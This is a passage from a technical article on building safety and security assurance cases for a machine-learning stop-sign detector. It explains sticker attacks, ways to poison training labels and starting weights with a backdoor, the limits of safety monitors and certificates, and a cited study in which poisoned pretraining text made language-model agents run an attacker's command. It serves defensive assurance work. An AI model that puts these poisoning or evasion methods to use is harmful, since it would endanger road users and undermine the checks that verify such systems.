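Johnson illustrates the conflict between updating and certification with Aurora, a vulnerability in power generation. In a test, an attack made a 27-tonne generator explode in less than four minutes. The attack involved relays meant to protect the generator, so a safety measure had given attackers a way in. Six years later, only two suppliers offered devices to prevent the attack. Johnson explains that fixes for safety-related systems can take years, partly because a significant change may require the operator to recertify the system.

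The detector could create the same problem. Suppose that, after the car goes on sale, somebody publishes a sticker pattern that hides stop signs from the detector. The developers add pictures of the stickers to the training data and retrain the model. The new model may resist that pattern, but the results in the safety case came from the old one. Nobody has measured how the new model performs in fog or whether it still meets SR1, SR2 and SR3. The maker must choose between leaving its cars open to a known attack while it runs new tests and immediately installing a detector that the existing safety evidence doesn't cover.

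Separate teams could easily miss this conflict, because the update strengthens the security argument while removing support from the safety argument. A synchronisation point before each update would let them agree which tests to repeat and whether to restrict the cars in the meantime. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) recommends requiring a retrained model to perform at least as well as its predecessor, and warns that retraining can affect other verification, including simulations and field data.

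### What the 2021 templates add

Bloomfield and colleagues wrote these templates at the consultancy Adelard for Dstl, the UK's defence science laboratory. The templates use Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), a notation that has much the same purpose as GSN. They cover requirements, hazard analysis, learned sensors, safety monitors and changes over time, with an autonomous transport vehicle and a surveillance drone in mind. Bloomfield and colleagues expect that unfriendly people may be present where the vehicle operates and want it to be reasonably resilient to attack, but they leave the analysis of particular threats to whoever deploys it.

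The most useful addition for an author is the *defeater*, a stated reason why a claim, evidence or an inference may fail. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, while an *undercutting* defeater is a reason to doubt it. Reviewers draw defeaters on the diagram, and the author answers them with further claims and evidence, changes the design, or weakens the original claim. The diagram can therefore show a possible attack before anyone has an answer to it.

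The templates list poisoning among the defeaters for the adequacy of training data, a prompt that none of the AMLAS patterns contains. However, the summary table of defeaters and possible mitigations for the learned sensor has no entry for poisoning. The nearest entry, for unvalidated data, suggests more checks and more diverse data. These might catch careless labels, but someone who plants a backdoor can make the altered images look ordinary. The templates therefore help an author identify poisoning as a concern but give little help in addressing it.

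The templates also separate the claim that evidence appears to show something from the claim that the evidence is trustworthy. Adequate security is one of the suggested supports for the second claim. For the detector, this would mean controlling who can edit the images, labels and test results.

Bloomfield and colleagues are less concerned about evasion. They conclude that formally verifying *pointwise robustness*, a measure of how well a classifier withstands small changes to an input, adds limited confidence. They judge the risk from such changes to be very small in practice for applications such as autonomous vehicles. That may be reasonable when the changes occur by chance, but not when an attacker chooses them.

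Another possible defence is a *safety monitor*, a simpler system that checks the learned component and takes over if something looks wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that a monitor may miss an erroneous output that stays within normal limits. For example, it could miss the error when a stop sign is hidden, because "no sign here" is a normal output on most stretches of road.

A map of known stop signs could reveal the error. Stickers don't alter the map, so the map and the detector are largely independent if an attacker can only alter signs. They are no longer independent if the attacker can also edit the map, and Bloomfield and colleagues note that vehicles may rely on maps their owners don't control.

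### The British code of practice

PAS 11281 is the British code of practice on how security affects road-vehicle safety. The British Standards Institution (BSI) first published it in December 2018. The current edition, BSI's *Connected automotive ecosystems* (2026), was published on 7 April 2026 and is free to download. GEA's *PAS 11281*, a trade association's notice, describes a PAS as a sponsored, fast-track informal standard without the status of a full British or international standard. The National Protective Security Authority sponsored the revision.

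The BSI code covers physical and cyber risks, and its scope includes roadside infrastructure, data and information. An altered stop sign therefore falls within it, even though nobody has touched the car. The code also covers risks that seem minor in isolation but grow through connections between systems. An altered sign could be such a risk, because thousands of cars use the same detector.

BSI broadly makes security managers responsible for identifying threats, vulnerabilities and possible mitigations, and safety managers responsible for assessing the consequences and managing the safety risk, though it doesn't treat this division as fixed. For the detector, the security specialists would find out whether stickers can hide a sign, and the safety engineers would work out what happens at the junction. The guidance covers the whole road-transport ecosystem, so anyone writing a safety argument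 still has to translate it into claims about a particular model and its data.

### Rewriting the stop-sign case

An author can now apply the node-by-node revision to the AMLAS example. The most important changes are these:

| Part of the case | Original content | Revised content |
|---|---|---|
| Operating environment | Roads, weather, light and traffic | Also people who may alter signs, and organisations that supply images, labels or starting weights |
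| A1.1 | Assumption: the system safety process has identified the requirements on the component | Goal: safety and security engineers have identified the requirements, including those that arise from the stated threat models |
| Obscuration range | None, 10%, 50% | Keep for natural causes; add any pattern that an attacker can place over up to 10% of the sign's face |
| Damage range | None, minor, severe | Keep for wear and accidents; add any deliberate marks within the same 10% |
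| G5.2, independence of verification | The developers don't see the verification data | Also, no outside supplier provides both training and verification data |

The new operating environment affects the whole argument, because G1.1 is a claim about the component in that environment. If an author writes only that "people may tamper with signs", the claim is impossible to support, because someone could remove the sign altogether. The description therefore has to limit the tampering, and one sensible limit is that a careful human driver could still recognise the sign. The car as a whole then has to handle missing signs, perhaps by consulting a map.

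As a goal, A1.1 would need supporting evidence, including the risk assessment and a record that security specialists took part. The revised process should produce a new safety requirement that the car can still stop at a sign altered within the stated limits.

SR1 alone may not be enough against an attacker. Suppose the team measures its 95% target as an average over all signs, and the detector finds unaltered signs in 97% of frames. If an attacker completely hides one sign in every thousand, the average falls only to about 96.9%. The detector still meets SR1, even though every car misses the altered signs. The new requirement must therefore apply to each sign separately.

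The obscuration range now needs a worst-case claim as well as an average. Let *c* be a pattern covering part of a sign, and *p*(*c*) the probability that the detector finds the sign in time for the car to stop. For an attacker who can cover 10% of the sign, the claim is that

min *p*(*c*) ≥ *t*, over every pattern *c* that covers at most 10% of the sign,

where *t* is the required probability. Random tests give little evidence about this minimum. If one pattern in 10,000 hides the sign, a team that tries 1,000 random patterns has about a 90% chance of finding none that work.

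The damage range needs the same worst-case claim. The natural ranges should stay in the case, because storms, and vandals who know nothing about the detector, will still damage signs.

The change to G5.2 guards against a supplier who corrupts both data sets. If the supplier labels every stop sign that has a certain sticker on it as a give-way sign, the detector learns the wrong answer, and that answer matches the labels in the verification data. Hiding the verification data from the developers does not prevent this.

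### The two new claims

After the revision, the author has two claims to support. Both can go under the hollow diamond at S2.2, beside the goals for performance and robustness. The numbers in the claims' threat models are illustrative. A real team would take them from its risk assessment and explain them in a justification.

| | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | No change within this attacker's power hides a stop sign from the detector for long enough to prevent the car from stopping | Nobody with this attacker's access has altered the training data or starting weights so that the detector misses stop signs |
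| What the attacker wants | Cars to run a chosen stop sign | Cars to run any stop sign that carries a chosen mark |
| What the attacker knows | The complete detector, how the team trained it, and any defence it uses | The type of model, the data requirements and the team's checks on incoming data |
| What the attacker can reach | Stop signs on public roads | One supplier's images and labels, or the starting weights before the team receives them; later, stop signs on public roads |
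| What the attacker can change | Up to 10% of a sign's face, with paint, scratches or stickers that leave it recognisable to a careful driver | Up to 1% of the training images and their labels, or any of the starting weights; later, a small sticker on a sign |
| What the attacker cannot change | Training data, starting weights, or the car's software and map | The team's training code, the final weights, or verification data from a separate supplier |

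Each claim covers only the attacker in its own column. An attacker who can cover 20% of a sign is outside the evasion claim, so the car's safety case has to state who deals with that attacker. Bloomfield and colleagues make a related distinction in their 2013 paper between resilience to the threats a system was designed to face and resilience to everything else.

The poisoning attacker can also put stickers on signs, because a backdoor does nothing until its trigger appears in the camera image. If one attacker could change only the data and the other only the signs, neither claim would cover someone who plants a backdoor during training and later puts its trigger on a sign.

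## Arguing that the model withstands adaptive attackers

The evasion claim is about the worst sign an attacker could produce, but most of the evidence in an AMLAS case is about average performance. A team might hope that good average performance is enough, because the car sees each sign in many frames and a detector that rarely misses one frame should hardly ever miss ten in a row.

### Why average results do not carry over

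SR1 requires the detector to find a stop sign in 95% of frames, so it may miss 5%. Suppose the car fails to stop only if the detector misses ten consecutive frames, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability of missing a given ten frames is then

0.05¹⁰ ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻¹⁴,

or about 1 in 10 trillion. An approach at 30 mph gives the detector about 180 frames, with about 170 places where such a run could begin, so the probability per sign is roughly 1 in 60 billion. This calculation is only an illustration. Paterson and colleagues set the 95%, but they do not claim that ten missed frames cause harm or that misses are independent.

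Independence between frames is doubtful even without an attacker. Frames a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same scene, so fog that hides the sign in one will probably hide it in the next. A sticker makes misses much more strongly correlated because it is on the sign in every frame. If its pattern makes the detector miss 99% of frames, the probability of ten misses in a row is about 0.99¹⁰, or 90%. The detector still averages 95% on ordinary signs, but the figure of 1 in 10 trillion no longer applies.

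A more careful reliability argument has the same difficulty. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability *λ* that a classifier gets its next random input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and calculate

*λ* = Σᵢ *Op*ᵢ *λ*ᵢ,

where *Op*ᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell *i*, and *λ*ᵢ is the probability of an error within that cell. The weights *Op*ᵢ make up the *operational profile*, a description of how often each kind of input occurs in use. To estimate *λ*ᵢ, they sample slightly altered versions of an image and count the errors.

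This is more informative than a test score because errors on common inputs count for more, and a model receives a worse result if it gets a test image right but fails on near copies of it. Because frames are not independent, Dong and colleagues count only the frame in which an object first appears. Their argument templates turn each step of the calculation into a claim, and each modelling assumption into a further claim that whoever writes the assurance case has to justify.

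One of these assumptions is that the data represents the inputs the model will receive in operation. An attacker can make it false. Suppose one stop sign in a million has a certain pattern of marks on it, and the detector always misses such signs. They add only 0.000001 to *λ*. But if somebody paints the pattern on the sign at a busy junction, its weight at that junction becomes 1, and every car with the detector misses the sign. The team could correct the weights afterwards, but the attacker could then switch to another pattern with a high *λ*ᵢ. The evasion claim therefore depends on the largest *λ*ᵢ within the attacker's reach, which can be high even when the weighted sum is low. Dong and colleagues do not claim that the sum covers attacks, and they leave security as an undeveloped branch of their template.

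### Four premises of the evasion claim

An author who wants to support the evasion claim needs four premises:

1. The threat model covers the attackers that the car will realistically meet.
2. The strongest attack that the testers ran is close to the strongest that such an attacker could run.
3. The result holds for the complete car on the road as well as for the model in the laboratory.
4. The attacks that still succeed are tolerable.

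The first premise depends on the risk assessment behind the threat model, and people can reasonably disagree about how much the attacker knows. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) consider an attacker with no access to the car's model the most realistic, because commercial systems are closed and the team knows of no general way to reverse-engineer them. In the threat model for the stop-sign detector, by contrast, the attacker has the complete detector.

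Assuming that the attacker has the model is probably safer, because a model is hard to keep secret once it is in every car. An attacker without the model can still rent the car and try one pattern after another.

The fourth premise conflicts with the wording of the claim. "No change within this attacker's power hides a stop sign" is false as soon as a tester finds one permitted pattern that works. The author then has to improve the detector, narrow the threat model or weaken the claim. The worst-case claim from the revised obscuration range is more workable, because it requires only a probability of at least *t* with each permitted pattern. The fourth premise then becomes a claim that *t* is high enough.

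A mathematical proof would make the second premise unnecessary, because it would cover every attack within some limit, including ones nobody has thought of.

### What a proof or certificate covers

Most proofs about neural networks concern *local robustness*. A model *h* is locally robust at an image *x*, within a distance *ε*, if

*h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*) for every *x′* with ‖*x′* − *x*‖ ≤ *ε*.

Dong and colleagues prefer a probabilistic measure of robustness, which is the share of inputs near *x* that the model labels correctly, weighted by how likely each input is. They argue that models are very rarely robust to every possible change, and that all practical applications accept some risk. This is a good argument about sensor noise, but a very small share of errors can be enough for an attacker.

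A very low probability of error under random changes does not rule out a successful attack. Dong and colleagues took an image of a handwritten digit from MNIST, a standard collection, and estimated that randomly changing each pixel by up to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, would cause an error with probability 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹. The image has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be about 10²³⁶ altered images, and more than 10²¹⁷ of them would cause an error. Random noise would almost never produce one, but an attacker calculates the change instead of drawing it at random. Dong and colleagues also ran a formal verification tool on the same region, and it could not confirm that the region was free of errors.

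*Randomized smoothing* gives a guarantee for larger models than most formal tools can handle. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) sets out its standard form. The developer makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, and runs the model on all of them. The most common label is the smoothed model's answer. If an attacker changes the original image slightly, the noisy copies as a group change only slightly, so a label with a large majority remains the most common.

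Let *σ* be the standard deviation of the noise and *p* a lower limit on the probability that the model gives the winning label to a noisy copy. No change shorter than

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*p*)

can alter the smoothed model's answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(*p*) is about 2.33, so *R* ≈ 1.16. This is a distance in the Euclidean norm. To measure a change, one squares the difference in every colour value, adds the squares and takes the square root.

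The developer estimates *p* from a limited number of copies, so the certificate comes with a confidence level. To be 99.9% confident that *p* is at least 0.99, a developer needs at least 688 noisy copies, even if the model labels them all the same. The certificate applies only to the smoothed model, so a car that runs the original model once per frame gets no guarantee.

A sticker is far outside this radius. Suppose the sign fills 40 by 40 pixels and the sticker covers 10% of it, which is 160 pixels, or 480 colour values. If the sticker changes each value by 0.5, the length of the change is 0.5 × √480 ≈ 11, more than nine times *R*. A radius of 1.16 allows a change of 0.5 in only five colour values, which is fewer than two pixels. To certify a radius of 11 with the same *p*, the developer would need noise with a standard deviation of about 4.7, which is nearly five times the difference between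 black and white and would hide the sign completely.

The certificate is correct, but it covers the wrong set of changes, so an author could not justify it as a translation of a requirement about stickers. Other researchers have designed certificates specifically for patches, which fit the claim better. The author would still have to check that such a certificate covers several separate stickers and applies to a detector that must find the sign as well as label it.

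### Connecting a tool's result to the car

Even a suitable proof about the detector must still be connected to a claim about the car. *Assurance Case Patterns for Cyber-Physical Systems with Deep Neural Networks* (Kaur, Ivanov and colleagues, 2020) proposes two patterns for making this connection. Both require an argument that the system is safe in a mathematical model that includes the neural network, and a separate argument that this mathematical model is accurate enough.

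In the *modular* pattern, the author chooses a property of the network, such as never misclassifying a stationary car. One branch of the argument shows that the modelled system is safe if the network has that property, and the other shows that the network has it. Tools that analyse a network by itself, including those for local robustness, supply evidence for the second branch. In the *holistic* pattern, a tool analyses the network and the rest of the modelled system together, so the network needs no separate specification.

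Kaur and colleagues illustrate the holistic pattern with a small racing car that drives along a known, empty hallway at up to 5 metres per second. A small network steers it using laser measurements of the distance to the walls. The tool Verisig can verify that the modelled car never hits a wall. Kaur and colleagues explain that this kind of verification doesn't work for networks that process camera images, because the images have too many dimensions. The holistic pattern is therefore currently of little use for a stop-sign detector.

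Their example of the modular pattern is closer. A car has to brake for a stationary car ahead, and beyond 30 metres it relies only on a camera and a network. One tool looks for collisions in the modelled system, assuming the network never misclassifies the stationary car. Another looks for images that the network misclassifies. Searching all possible images is infeasible, so this tool first searches a simplified function whose only input is the stationary car's position, and then tries the suspicious positions on the real network.

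When the tool finds no errors, the author can rely on that result only if the simplified function reveals every position where the network fails. Kaur and colleagues leave this claim undeveloped, along with the claim that their model of the car and its surroundings is accurate. They say the examples are illustrations, not attempts to convince anyone that the systems are safe.

Closing both gaps would still not account for an attacker. The search varies only the position of the stationary car, so it excludes a car with a misleading pattern painted on its back. The choice of what to vary acts as a threat model, even though nobody wrote it as one.

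The modular pattern still suits the evasion claim because it divides the work sensibly between the car's engineers and the model's testers. The property required of the detector might be that it finds the sign at least once in any ten consecutive frames, whatever permitted pattern is on the sign. The engineers would show that a car with such a detector stops in time, and the testers would try to show that the detector has the property. For stickers covering 10% of a sign, most of the testers' evidence will have to come from attacks on the detector.

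### What a failed attack shows

Let *m* be the detector's lowest probability of finding the sign in time, over all permitted patterns. The author needs to show that *m* is at least *t*, but testing gives only an upper limit on *m*. If the detector has a 98% chance of finding the sign in time with the worst pattern the testers found, then *m* is at most 98%. It could be zero if they missed a worse pattern.

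Dong and colleagues also tested the handwritten digit with an attack called DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and it found one of size 0.3151. This proves that the model is not robust at that distance, but not that it is robust at 0.3, because, as they point out, DeepFool isn't guaranteed to find the smallest change. On a different model, trained on small colour photographs, DeepFool found an error at a distance of only 0.0189, which refutes any claim that the model is robust at a larger distance. When an attack fails, it supports a robustness claim only to the extent that the attack is good at finding errors.

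Researchers have often overestimated the strength of the attacks they use to test their own defences. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues defeated thirteen defences that had recently appeared at leading machine-learning conferences. The inventors of these defences had already tried to test them with adaptive attacks. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to the defence. Five years later, the NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues still described the same cycle of weak tests followed by stronger attacks.

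A team that runs a standard attack tool on its detector and finds nothing has therefore learned fairly little, especially if the detector includes a defence that the tool's designers had never seen. The case needs a separate argument about the quality of the attack, which the author can attach to an assurance claim point on the test results. Several observations would help:

- The testers had the complete detector, including any anomaly detector or other defence, and attacked all of it together.
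- Giving the search more time no longer produces worse patterns.
- Calculated patterns do more damage than random ones. If they don't, something is wrong with the calculation.
- The attack succeeds when the testers remove the 10% limit and let it cover the whole sign. An attack that fails even then must be faulty, because none of the sign is left to recognise.
- A second team, working separately, fails to find a much worse pattern.

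All of these make it less likely that the testers missed an easy attack, but none turns an upper limit into a lower one. A reviewer will have to judge whether that reduced likelihood is enough.

When an attack succeeds, developers often respond with *adversarial training*, in which they attack the model during training and teach it the correct answers for the altered images. Dong and colleagues measured the effect on several models. On the small colour photographs, adversarial training reduced the estimated probability of an error on an operational input from 0.32 to 0.10, but raised the error rate on unaltered test images from 8.5% to 16.3%.

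The results were worse for a wheeled robot that had to detect five kinds of traffic sign. Adversarial training reduced the detector's average precision on the test set from 0.99 to 0.79 for stop signs, and from 0.99 to 0.52 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that such a large loss can make the detector less reliable overall. A detector with those figures would also fail MLR1, which requires at least 0.90 for stop signs, so in this case a security fix undermined the safety evidence. This is only one example, and a larger model with more data might lose less precision.

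### Stickers on real signs and commercial cars

The third premise is that laboratory results carry over to the car, and the evidence is mixed. According to Wang and colleagues, the 2018 sticker attack by Eykholt and colleagues had a reported success rate of 63.5% against the model its inventors designed it for, but only 18.9% against a model they had not used. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system, using altered speed-limit signs that consistently fooled one car in real driving conditions.

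To test whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general, Wang and colleagues used four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from popular brands in the United States. They do not reveal which car is which. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed-limit signs, which gives five pairs of car and sign. The researchers reproduced three published attacks that hide signs: RP₂ (the attack by Eykholt and colleagues), SIB and FTE. They calculated the stickers for each attack on two publicly available detectors, without access to the cars' own models, which gave 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector.

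They tested each combination three times in an empty rooftop car park, on sunny afternoons at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the car failed to display the sign to the driver. Every car displayed the unaltered signs every time.

| Attack | Success against an unfamiliar model, as first reported | Combinations in which it fooled a commercial car |
|---|---|---|
| RP₂ | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
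| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

Both successes were on the stop sign and the same car, and each worked in all three runs. Over all 30 combinations, the success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. An attacker who wants to fool the vulnerable car will use one of the two attacks that worked rather than pick a combination at random, so the low overall rate understates the risk to that car.

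The results also show that laboratory figures poorly predict what happens on a car. The attack with the lowest reported rate fooled a commercial car in all three runs. The attack with the highest rate fooled no commercial car in these tests, although its inventors had previously succeeded against an unidentified commercial vehicle. An author therefore needs tests of the complete car, because it may be harder or easier to fool than the model in the laboratory.

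These tests would give only limited support to a claim of robustness. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a true success rate as high as 63%, at the 95% confidence level. The low speed may also have made signs harder to hide. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph but less than four at 30 mph, so the tested cars had many more chances to detect each sign than they would have on most roads. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. They counted every car sold by five brands, but tested one model from each of four.

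### How a car's memory changes the attack

Wang and colleagues suspect that one reason for the low success rate is *spatial memorization*, their name for a feature that stores a detected sign and its position until the car has driven past. To test this, they showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars had retained the sign. Ordinary object tracking typically keeps a detection for no more than three seconds.

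To hide a sign from a car with such a memory, an attacker has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose a pattern works 90% of the time at each of ten distances, independently. It hides the sign for the whole approach only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35% of the time, but researchers who average their success over the distances would report 90%. Wang and colleagues found that some published attacks have success rates of about 50% to 90% by the older measures but 6.6% or less when the memory is taken into account, even if the attacker has full access to the detector.

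However, memory cannot explain all the results. The stickers fooled the car that remembers stop signs, but the other car that recognises them resisted every attack, although it does not remember them. The resistant car's detector presumably happens to respond differently to these patterns, but the tests do not show why.

The figure of 6.6% is also weaker evidence than it looks. These attacks predate Wang and colleagues' description of the memory, so their designers had no reason to concentrate on the distances at which the patterns failed. An adaptive attacker would concentrate on those distances. If an author wants to rely on a car's memory as a defence, testers have to design attacks against the detector and the memory together, as they would for any other defence.

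The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to see a sign that isn't there, because one false detection is enough. If a fake sign fools the detector 10% of the time at each of ten distances, it succeeds at least once in about 65% of approaches. For the stop-sign detector, a longer memory would therefore support the evasion claim but undermine SR2, the requirement on false detections. The engineers could require several detections before the car remembers a sign, but each extra detection required makes it slightly easier for an attacker to hide a real one. They have to weigh this trade-off for the whole car, because the detector's own test results don't show it.

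### How much success is tolerable

The fourth premise needs a value for *t*. For accidental failures, engineers can combine the probability of missing a sign with the number of signs on the road. But an altered sign stays in one place and affects everyone who passes. Suppose 500 cars with the detector pass a junction each day, and *t* is 99%. Up to five cars a day could then run the stop sign, or up to 35 in a week if nobody reports it.

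Whether that is acceptable depends on the junction, the traffic and whether something else, such as a map of known signs, would stop the car. If the safety engineers decide that *t* has to be far higher than 99%, testers will need many more runs for each pattern. To show with 95% confidence that the detector has at least a 99.9% chance of success against a single pattern, they would need about 3,000 runs without a failure. They could do most of these in a simulator, but only if they can show that it reproduces printed stickers, changing light and the car's camera well enough.

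### The completed sub-argument

The evasion argument can now go under the hollow diamond (◇) at S2.2 in the AMLAS pattern. The entries below assume the team has smoothed the detector, attacked it adaptively and driven the car past altered signs. In these entries, ◇ marks each goal that still lacks support.

| Node | Content | Available evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top goal | With any permitted pattern on a stop sign, the detector finds the sign in time for the car to stop, with probability at least *t* | The goals below | Depends on every open goal |
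| Context | The attacker has the complete detector and can cover up to 10% of the sign's face, leaving it recognisable to a careful driver | Threat model | Stated |
| Strategy | Argue over the threat model, the permitted changes, the complete car and the remaining successes | None needed | Stated |
| Goal: threat model | The threat model covers the attackers that the car will realistically meet | Joint safety and security risk assessment | ◇ The 10% limit needs a justification based on how people actually alter signs |
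| Goal: small changes | No change to a tested image with a Euclidean length below *R* alters the smoothed model's label for the sign | Randomized-smoothing certificates | Supported for those images, at the stated confidence; does not cover stickers |
| Goal: stickers and paint | No permitted pattern reduces the detector's probability of success below *t* | Worst result from adaptive attacks | ◇ The tests give only an upper limit on robustness |
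| Goal at the assurance claim point | The testers' strongest attack is close to the strongest available to this attacker | Attack records, checks on the search, and a second team's results | ◇ Rests on expert judgement |
| Goal: complete car | The result holds for the converted model, camera and memory, at normal road speeds | Drives past printed patterns, supported by simulation | ◇ The team has tested only some patterns, distances and lighting conditions |
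| Goal: remaining successes | A failure probability of up to 1 − *t* at an altered sign is tolerable | Safety analysis of junctions, maps and reporting times | ◇ The safety engineers have not yet set *t* |

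## Arguing that the training data and starting weights were not poisoned

The poisoning claim is that nobody with the stated attacker's access has altered the training data or starting weights so that the detector misses stop signs. Unlike the evasion claim, it concerns events before the team had a detector to test, some of them at other companies. AMLAS requires the team to show that its data is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, but an attacker who has read those requirements can poison the data in a way that still meets all of them.

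### A poisoned data set that meets the requirements

Suppose the team has 50,000 training images, 1,000 for each of 50 kinds of road sign. An attacker at the company that supplies the images wants cars to drive past any stop sign with a small yellow square on it. Assume 50 poisoned images are enough to teach the detector this behaviour.

The attacker could deliver 50 photographs of stop signs that carry the square and label them as give-way signs. Alternatively, the attacker could keep every label correct by adding the square to 50 photographs of give-way signs and slightly distorting each sign so that its usual features are harder to learn from. The detector then relies on the square to recognise a give-way sign, so it misclassifies a stop sign with the square as a give-way sign. Turner, Tsipras and Madry described such *label-consistent* backdoors in 2019.

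| Property | Stop signs with a false label | Give-way signs with the correct label |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Real photographs from a suitable camera, showing signs that UK roads have | The same |
| Completeness | The attacker spreads the images over the weather and light conditions, so every combination keeps its samples | The same |
| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, as DR3 requires, but the label is false | The box and the label are both correct |
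| Balance | The attacker delivers 50 fewer ordinary give-way signs, so each class still has 1,000 images | The altered images replace ordinary ones, so the count stays at 1,000 |

The false labels break the broader accuracy property, because Hawkins and colleagues want each label to be true of its sample. However, DR3 mentions only the boxes, and the team will not notice a false label unless somebody looks at one of the 50 images. The correctly labelled images break none of the requirements. All four properties concern how well the data represents the road, and an attacker can add a rare, harmful pattern without making the data less representative in any way that the team measures.

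An even simpler method for someone with access to the labels is to draw no box around a stop sign that carries the square. In training, the detector treats everything outside the boxes as background, so it learns to ignore such signs. The random check that Paterson and colleagues describe will not reveal this if the checkers sample boxes, so they have to sample whole images and look for unmarked signs.

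### Clean test results and shared sources

If none of the team's verification images shows a yellow square, a detector with the backdoor can get the same score as one without it, no matter how many ordinary images the team adds.

Ordinary tests can fail to reveal a backdoor in a language model. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models to operate a computer by typing commands. They poisoned 0.1% of the text used in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, so that a model would run an attacker's command when it encountered a file path containing a particular company's name. The poisoned models produced the command in 0.0% of samples on a standard set of ordinary requests. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on tests of general ability, compared with 58.3% for a model of the same size trained on clean text.

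The revised case bars any outside supplier from providing both training and verification data, because the same false labels could appear in both. Such labels can also raise the score of a model with a backdoor. If 10 of 10,000 verification images show a stop sign with the square and the label "give way", a detector without the backdoor is marked wrong on those 10 and scores 0.1 percentage points lower than one with it. If the internal test data has the same false labels, a team comparing candidate models has a slight reason to choose the one with the backdoor.

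Getting the verification images from a separate supplier removes this false reward, but those images are unlikely to show the trigger, so the team still hasn't tested for the backdoor. The separation is also incomplete if the testers create difficult conditions by altering images from the training supplier, because altered copies of poisoned images keep their false labels and bring the poison into the verification data.

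### Where poison could enter the stop-sign example

Paterson and colleagues describe several steps at which an outsider, or a dishonest insider, could affect the detector.

| Step in the AMLAS example | What an attacker could do | A check that would help |
|---|---|---|
| The team uses images collected in Germany | Put the square on real signs before photographing them, or edit the files later | Compare the images with a second, unconnected collection |
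| The team removes signs that UK roads don't have | Also delete honest images of signs with stickers, which would have taught the detector to ignore stickers | Keep the original set and have someone else repeat the deletion |
| People draw and label the boxes by hand | Give stop signs with the square a false label or no box | Have people who don't work together label the same images |
| The team adds synthetic images of heavy rain | Change the software so that it adds the trigger to some images | Generate the images again with a separately obtained copy of the software |
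| The team starts from the weights of a truck's network | Plant a backdoor before the team receives the weights | Start from random weights, or examine how the truck's developers trained theirs |

The checks on labels and synthetic images adapt advice that Hawkins and colleagues give about accidental errors. For a system that spots bush fires in satellite images, they suggest having at least three people agree on each label. They also recommend recording a simulator's configuration so that others can repeat the data collection. Both measures need more independence against an attacker, because three labellers at one dishonest contractor can agree on a false label, and rerunning an altered simulator reproduces the poisoned images.

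The truck's weights are the hardest entry point to examine. Paterson and colleagues justify reusing them by the similarity between driving a truck and driving a car. That similarity is a good reason to expect faster training, but it has no bearing on whether somebody planted a backdoor in the weights. It might even help a backdoor survive, because further training may change the weights little if they need little adjustment. Clean images also don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't directly correct the planted behaviour.

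Hu and colleagues show that a backdoor can survive retraining on clean data. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then put each model through three more stages of training on clean data. In the most successful version of the attack, 92.0% of test prompts with the trigger produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts after the first clean stage, and 92.7% did after the last. These were language models, so we can't tell from this result how likely a backdoor is to survive in a road-sign detector. But an author can't assume that retraining on clean images will remove one. Starting from random weights, as the SMIRK team did, avoids the problem but takes more computation and probably more data.

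### How many images to inspect

The most direct check on the data is to look at a random sample. If a set of *N* images includes *K* poisoned ones and an inspector examines *n* images, the probability that the sample includes at least one poisoned image is about

1 − (1 − *n*/*N*)^*K*.

If 50 of 50,000 images are poisoned, a random 1% sample of 500 has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰) of including at least one. For a 95% chance, the inspector has to examine about 2,900 images. At a minute per image, that takes roughly 48 hours of work, which a carmaker can easily afford.

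The inspector also has to recognise a poisoned image. If the inspector recognises only half of them, checking 2,900 images gives a 77% chance of finding one, and a 95% chance requires checking about 5,800. If the inspector recognises one in ten, a 95% chance requires about 29,000. A stop sign labelled "give way" is obvious to anyone who compares the image with its label, but a correctly labelled give-way sign with a sticker and faint distortion looks like an ordinary vandalised sign in a mediocre photograph. The inspector could miss nearly all such images, in which case even inspecting the whole set would not help.

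The team could find the poisoned images much more easily if it knew which class the attacker had chosen. The 50 images are 0.1% of the whole set but 5% of the give-way class, so examining about 57 images from that class would give a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the attacker could have chosen any of the 50 classes, and examining 57 images from each means examining 2,850, hardly fewer than before.

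An attacker can also make detection harder by poisoning fewer images. If 10 are enough for the attack to work, the inspector has to examine about 13,000 images for the same 95% chance of finding one. Detection is easiest if the attacker alters 500 images, the 1% maximum in the threat model, because a sample of 500 would then include a poisoned image more than 99% of the time. A sensible attacker uses the smallest number that works, so the author should calculate the sample size for that number.

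### The missing sub-argument

Inspection cannot show that nobody altered the training data or starting weights. As with the evasion claim, the author needs a claim that evidence could support, such as "any poison this attacker introduced does not stop the detector from finding stop signs". Five goals can support this claim under the hollow diamond (◇) at S2.2. They would not all fit into the AMLAS data pattern, because the starting weights are not data. In the table, ◇ marks goals that still lack some of their support.

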